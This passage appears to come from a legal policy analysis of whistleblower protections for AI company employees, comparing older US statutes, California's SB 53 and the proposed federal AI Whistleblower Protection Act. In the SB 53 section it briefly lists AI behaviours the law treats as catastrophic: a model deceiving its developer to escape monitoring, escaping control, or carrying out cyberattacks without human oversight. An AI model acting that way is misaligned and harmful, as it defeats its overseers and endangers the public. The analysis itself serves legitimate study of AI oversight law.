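A contract can also bind the people who sign it more tightly than the general law does, so it does not simply rank below a regulation. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court made a former CIA officer give up his profits from a book because he had published it without the agency review required by his secrecy agreement. The government did not claim that the book contained classified information. An intelligence agency has a stronger claim to secrecy than a company, but the case shows how much weight courts can give to a signed secrecy agreement.

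OpenAI also has real reasons for secrecy. A competitor could copy the design of an unreleased model, and someone who stole the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) could run it without safeguards. The Free Press Journal noted that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. In *MacLean*, Roberts left similar concerns to Congress, which had already protected MacLean. If a court did the same in an AI case, most employees would have only whatever protection they can find in older laws.

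### What the older laws protect

The table sets out the main limits on what a private employer can keep secret.

| Law | Who is covered | Permitted recipients | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Anyone, including staff of privately held companies | SEC staff | Possible violations of securities law |
| 18 U.S.C. 1833(b) | Any individual, including contractors and consultants | Government officials or a lawyer, in confidence; a court, under seal | Suspected violations of law; for court filings, the matter of the lawsuit |
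| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Employees in California | Government agencies; people in the company who can investigate or correct the problem; public bodies holding an inquiry | Violations of a statute, rule or regulation |
| Public policy limits on contracts | People bound by a contract | Depends on the case | Usually crimes or other breaches of law |
| 41 U.S.C. 4712 | Staff of federal contractors, subcontractors and grant recipients | Congress, inspectors general, contract officials, law enforcement, courts, and company officials who handle misconduct | Misconduct connected with a federal contract or grant; substantial and specific danger to public health or safety |

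None of the four written laws in the table protects a disclosure to a reporter the way the WPA does, and none lists private evaluators such as METR or independent researchers such as Greenblatt among the recipients. Korbak and Balesni would therefore have difficulty relying on them, even if everything in their letter is true.

The trade secret provision, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), comes from the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. It gives people immunity under federal and state trade secret law when they report a suspected violation of law in confidence to an official or a lawyer. It could protect an engineer who shows a prosecutor secret test results that prove a fraud. But the immunity is a defence against a lawsuit or prosecution, and it does not bar the employer from dismissing the engineer.

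The same provision requires employers to mention the immunity in contracts that govern confidential information. This notice is the closest private equivalent to the statement of whistleblower rights that 5 U.S.C. 2302(b)(13) requires in federal agencies' agreements, but it covers only one immunity, not whistleblower rights in general. The penalty for omitting it is also much milder. An agency that omits the statement cannot enforce the agreement, whereas a company that omits the notice can still sue the employee for taking trade secrets but cannot recover punitive damages or its legal fees.

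California's section 1102.5 protects jobs and forbids company policies that prevent the disclosures it covers. It applies even when reporting the problem is part of the employee's duties, which would help safety staff in particular. Once an employee shows that a report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. But the section does not apply when an employer acts against someone for violating trade secret confidentiality, and OpenAI might argue that this exception covers the 2026 dismissals.

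The two employees who warned executives that OpenAI was monitoring its tests poorly chose permitted recipients if those executives could correct the problem. But Section 1102.5 would protect the employees only if they also reasonably believed that the poor monitoring was illegal, which may be easier to show now that California's SB 53 regulates frontier developers.

An employee outside these statutes can sometimes sue for dismissal in violation of public policy. In *Green v. Ralee Engineering Co.* (1998), a quality inspector said he lost his job for objecting when his company shipped defective aircraft parts. The California Supreme Court let him base his claim on federal aviation safety regulations because a statute authorised them and they served public safety. Regulations can therefore help protect whistleblowers under California law, although a regulation could not remove MacLean's protection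 under federal law. AI staff would find such a claim harder to bring because far fewer binding safety rules apply to AI models than to aircraft, and a general belief that a model is dangerous is not enough.

Courts can also refuse to enforce a confidentiality agreement when the public interest clearly outweighs the interest in enforcing it. In *Lachman v. Sperry-Sun Well Surveying Co.* (1972), a surveying firm had promised to keep its results secret, then told a neighbouring owner that its client's oil well ran under the neighbour's land. The Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit refused to enforce the promise because doing so would have helped conceal a theft. This limit is the most flexible, since it covered a disclosure to a private party, but also the least predictable.

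Mary Cafasso lost such an argument in *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), before the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California. She had suspected her employer of defrauding the government and copied about eleven gigabytes of its files. The court upheld the company's claim that she had breached her confidentiality agreement. It said that even if public policy could excuse taking documents, she would have to justify taking so many. An AI researcher who copied a whole folder of model designs to prove one safety problem would probably meet the same objection.

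Section 4712 comes closest to the WPA. It uses the same standard of substantial and specific danger, it covers reports made inside the company, and an employer cannot make staff sign the protection away. A similar statute, 10 U.S.C. 4701, covers Defense Department contractors. These laws could matter a great deal as AI companies sell more services to the government. An employee who told a congressional committee that an unreleased model could help people make a virus might have a good claim without pointing to any violation.

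The statute's reach inside a large AI company is less certain. It protects an "employee of a contractor", and a company may do its government work through a separate entity. In 2025, for example, the Defense Department made an agreement worth up to $200 million with OpenAI Public Sector LLC. A safety researcher employed by another part of OpenAI might first have to prove that the law applied to her. On 30 April 2026, the Senate passed a bill that would expand the contractor protections if it became law.

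## Laws written for AI whistleblowers: California's SB 53 and the federal bill

California has enacted a whistleblower law for AI companies, and a federal bill has been before Congress since May 2025. Both cover some warnings of danger even if the employer has broken no law, as the WPA does, but neither protects an employee who goes to the press.

### What SB 53 covers

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, lists only two that could be publicly identified in January 2026, xAI and OpenAI. There are probably more by now.

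SB 53 protects a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). These incidents include a theft of model weights that causes injury or property loss, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. LawAI notes that a court could therefore read the definition to cover anyone who works on information security, or only the few people who handle catastrophic risks. The law does not cover contractors.

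A covered employee may report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety", which is almost the WPA's wording. But the danger must result from a "catastrophic risk", which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident, in which the model does one of three things:

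- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escapes the control of its developer or user.

A risk of 49 deaths is too small to qualify. A cyberattack that a human directs doesn't count, however much damage it does, and neither do risks from the federal government's lawful activities. The employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists, but that belief must extend to how large a future disaster would be.

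Under SB 53, a covered employee may report to California's Attorney General, to "a federal authority", to someone with authority over her, or to another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. LawAI warns that "federal authority" may not include members of Congress.

SB 53 also bars developers from making or enforcing any internal rule, policy or contract that prevents these reports. California's older whistleblower law, section 1102.5, bars a "rule, regulation, or policy" of this kind, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee summarizes it, but does not mention contracts. According to OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers*, adding contracts stops companies from cancelling the protection with a broad nondisclosure agreement.

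SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A secrecy clause in a Defense Department contract might therefore override the state's protection, although the TSA's regulation could not override the WPA. The employee would then have to rely on the federal statutes that protect contractors' employees.

If a developer retaliates, the employee can sue, with the same burden of proof as under section 1102.5. She can also ask for a temporary court order while the case continues, and the judge must consider whether the retaliation would frighten her colleagues. LawAI puts the state's fine for retaliation at no more than $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for breaking SB 53's safety rules, so the threat of a lawsuit is probably the stronger deterrent.

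Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the employee who made the report, and show the reports to officers and directors every quarter. An employee can use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. She could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified her and retaliated.

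SB 53 matters to most staff mainly because it creates new legal duties for their employers. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and they may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Section 1102.5 protects employees who report illegal conduct, so an engineer outside the safety team can now tell a government agency that her company has ignored its own framework, without having to show that this created a catastrophic risk.

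### Why California chose a narrow law

Early drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. According to the San Francisco Public Press, amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025 limited protection to employees in safety roles and restricted what they could report. An expert panel convened by Governor Gavin Newsom had recommended covering contractors and third parties as well. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said he could not recall the details of the changes, and the legislature does not publish who requests amendments.

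Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that had supported an early draft, said that a whistleblower would now need "a crystal ball" to know that a safety problem would cause enough damage. This exaggerates the burden, since the employee needs reasonable cause, not proof, but a cautious employee might well read the law the same way.

The San Francisco Public Press also reports that employees can come forward only after someone has been hurt, unless they are disclosing a predicted catastrophe or a violation of law. This seems to confuse two definitions. Most "critical safety incidents" involve harm that has already happened, but the law uses that term to define which employees it covers. Those employees may report a danger before anyone is hurt.

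Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended a narrower law. He argued that if too many people had these protections, more would use them unfairly, and that companies had a legitimate interest in protecting their trade secrets. SB 53's limits on disclosure weaken this argument. The law lets employees talk only to officials and colleagues, not to journalists or competitors, and it exempts their reports from California's public records law. The Attorney General may pass a report to other parts of government but must first "strongly consider" the risk to trade secrets. Gandhi's concern about unfair use does not explain why a contractor who tests models for dangerous abilities should have less protection than an employee who does the same work.

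### The federal bill

On 15 May 2025, three Republican and three Democratic senators, led by Chuck Grassley, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), or AWPA, in the U.S. Congress. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors throughout the AI industry, not only at frontier developers.

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (AWPA) would protect workers who report a violation of federal law connected with AI, a security lapse that might let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology, or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The bill has no minimum number of deaths. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, imagine a company whose tests show that its new model can plan and execute cyberattacks causing tens of millions of dollars in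 damage. The company adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to get around, then releases the model. An employee who told a regulator would have a good claim under the AWPA. Under SB 53 she might not, because the damage could fall far below $1 billion and a human might direct the attacks.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, want Congress to delete the phrase "failure to appropriately respond" from the federal bill. The phrase does not appear in the WPA. They argue that an employee would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company handled it badly, and that a company could call almost any response appropriate, however superficial. Their objection seems right. Under the WPA, MacLean had to show that he reasonably believed the cancelled missions were dangerous, but he did not also have to show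 that his agency had responded badly.

The federal bill protects reports to regulators, law enforcement agencies, the Attorney General, any member of Congress, and people in the company who can act on them. An employee who suffers retaliation would file a complaint with the Labor Department and could take the case to a federal jury if the department had not decided it within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back and receive twice her lost wages with interest, plus compensation that includes her legal costs. No contract or company policy could waive these rights, and no agreement could force her into arbitration first.

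### Secrets and the word "lawful"

The AWPA has no exception like "specifically prohibited by law", and it does not mention classified or export-controlled information. But it protects only a "lawful act" of reporting, a phrase Congress also used in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002.

That word could exclude some of the most serious warnings. An engineer who emails classified test results to a member of Congress over an ordinary account is probably committing a crime, so the AWPA would not protect her. A federal employee has a safer choice because the WPA protects even classified reports to an inspector general, but the AWPA creates no special route for classified information. Export controls should matter less, since they mainly restrict transfers abroad or to foreign nationals, and the bill's government recipients are American officials.

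The outcome is less clear when the disclosure breaks only a regulation. MacLean won partly because the WPA contrasts "law" with "law, rule, or regulation". The AWPA instead refers to violations of "Federal law, including rules and regulations", which treats regulations as a kind of law. A court could therefore hold that an employee who breaks a valid secrecy regulation has not acted lawfully. Agencies could then use regulations to remove AI workers' whistleblower protection, which the TSA could not do to MacLean. The employee could answer that Congress would not have protected these reports and then let agencies forbid them, which is close to what Chief Justice Roberts wrote in 2015. Congress could avoid the dispute by listing the secrets it wants to exclude, as it did in the WPA.

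### The bill's prospects

The Senate referred the AWPA to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. Sen. Chuck Grassley's office announced in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that 22 groups had written to the committee's chairman in support. In 2025, Bullock and Arnold thought the bill was as likely to pass as any AI measure they had seen, because industry had not pushed back much. As of December 2026, it appears to still be in committee.

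In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed protections nearly identical to those in the whistleblower bill as an amendment, S.Amdt. 6115, to the annual defence bill. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) called this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote, because Congress treats the defence bill as one it must pass. It is unclear whether the final defence bill will include the amendment.

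A third proposal, the Great American AI Act, is still a draft. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released it on 4 June to collect comments before introducing it (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). It includes whistleblower protections for employees, but Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that it would also restrict state AI laws for three years. If that restriction suspended SB 53's safety rules, Californian employees would have fewer violations to report, so the draft could weaken their position even while giving them new federal rights. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* says that many observers expect it to fail because parts of industry and some members of Congress oppose it.

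### What supporters still want

Sayidali and colleagues support the federal proposals but identify three gaps. The first affects employees who have not yet spoken up. The AWPA would stop a company from enforcing a nondisclosure agreement against a whistleblower, but the company could still ask staff to sign one, and many would not know that it was unenforceable. Sayidali and colleagues suggest a remedy modeled on SEC Rule 21F-17, which makes merely imposing such an agreement a violation. One case under that rule in the 2024 fiscal year ended in an $18 million penalty. SB 53 similarly bans making these contracts with covered employees, so Congress could also borrow from California.

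The second gap is in protection for outside testers. AI companies rely on independent researchers, many of whom are not on the company's payroll, to look for dangerous behaviour in their models. A company that dislikes their findings can cut off their access. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. This would protect most invited evaluators, but not a researcher who tests a public model uninvited.

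The last gap is equity, which OpenAI used as leverage over departing staff until 2024. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures in which equity makes up 44 to 57 per cent of engineers' pay at Anthropic. The AWPA promises double back pay but doesn't mention equity, and courts disagree about how to value shares that have not vested or cannot be freely sold. An employee might win her case and still lose most of what the company had promised her. Both papers recommend that the bill mention equity explicitly, which would require adding one sentence.

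It may also be hard to prove why a company fired someone. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that the firing was unrelated to her concerns. California law already presumes retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of certain protected reports, and Gitau and colleagues want the same presumption in the AWPA. The employer could still rebut the presumption with evidence of another reason.

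### New York and Illinois

Whistleblowers under New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, rely on the state's general labour law. That law protects workers who reasonably believe that their employer's conduct poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", as the San Francisco Public Press reports. It covers contractors, and LawAI notes that a serious risk to a single person is enough. Before going to a public body, the worker must generally make a good-faith effort to tell the employer. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI safety law, and since 2025 its general Whistleblower Act has covered good-faith reports to a supervisor or government agency about substantial and specific dangers. AI staff in these two states may therefore be able to report a lawful but dangerous practice more easily than staff in California, whose AI-specific law protects such warnings much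 more narrowly.

### A cancelled safety test

MacLean's agency cancelled missions because it had run out of money for hotels and overtime. Suppose a large AI company in California cancels a safety test to save money but keeps the new model's release date. The test would have shown whether the model can carry out major cyberattacks on its own. A researcher on the safety team finds out what happened and tells her manager, then a government body, then an outside evaluator, and finally a reporter. The table shows which disclosures the law would protect, assuming that she reasonably believes what she reports.

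| She tells | WPA, if her employer were a federal agency | Older law for private staff | SB 53 | AWPA, if enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Protected if the danger is substantial and specific | Protected if she reports a violation of law, or a danger at a federal contractor | Protected if she reports a catastrophic risk or a breach of SB 53 | Protected if the company failed to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger |
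| A government body | Protected, with special routes for classified information | Protected on the same grounds, if the law covers that body | Protected on the same grounds, if she goes to the Attorney General or a federal authority | Protected on the same grounds, if she goes to a regulator, law enforcement or Congress |
| An outside evaluator | Protected unless the information is classified or a statute specifically forbids disclosure | Generally not protected | Not protected | Probably not protected, unless the evaluator works for the company |
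| A reporter | Protected, with the same two exceptions | Generally not protected | Not protected | Not protected |

Her first difficulty is that a missing test does not prove that the model is dangerous. MacLean could point to recent briefings about hijackers, and she would need comparable evidence, such as an earlier version of the model breaking into computer systems during testing. Under the WPA she could also allege that the cancellation was gross mismanagement, which does not require showing a danger. The older private-sector laws mostly require a violation, and cancelling a test to save money is not usually illegal.

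SB 53 helps her most if the company promised the test in its published safety framework. Breaking that promise would violate the law, and she could report it without estimating how many people might die. But a company can change its framework and has 30 days to publish the change and its reasons. If it removed the test from the framework before cancelling the test, she might have to rely on the catastrophic risk standard. Under the AWPA, the cancellation could count as the "failure to appropriately respond", although the company would probably say that a cheaper test was enough.

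At the second step, her choice of government body matters. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests advanced models, could probably understand her warning better than most. It seems to be a "federal authority" under SB 53, but it does not regulate companies, so the AWPA might not cover a report to it. The AWPA does cover reports to a member of Congress, but a member may not be a "federal authority" under SB 53. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act might also protect her if her company were publicly traded and had misled investors about the test.

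The largest difference comes at the third step. The WPA protects disclosures to anyone, except for certain secrets, while SB 53 and the AWPA list the people an employee may tell. Neither list includes independent evaluators. The AWPA might still cover an evaluator the company had hired to investigate, because it protects reports to "another individual working for the employer" who can investigate the problem. That argument could have helped someone in Tomek Korbak's position at OpenAI, since OpenAI had asked METR to investigate the Hugging Face incident, but it would fail if a court decided that an independent evaluator does not work for the company it examines.

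Neither list includes the reporter, either. Bullock and Arnold defend this limit, arguing that a broader law might let a disgruntled employee hand technical secrets to competitors. Gitau and colleagues would protect public disclosure of unclassified information if official channels had failed or would be futile, or if the danger was imminent and serious. They say that letting employees go directly to the public would be unprecedented in the United States, but the WPA has long allowed federal employees to do so, and MacLean won his case on that basis. Their proposal is stricter than the WPA because it normally expects the employee to try official channels first. The researcher would meet that condition if her manager and the government body had both failed to act adequately within a reasonable time.
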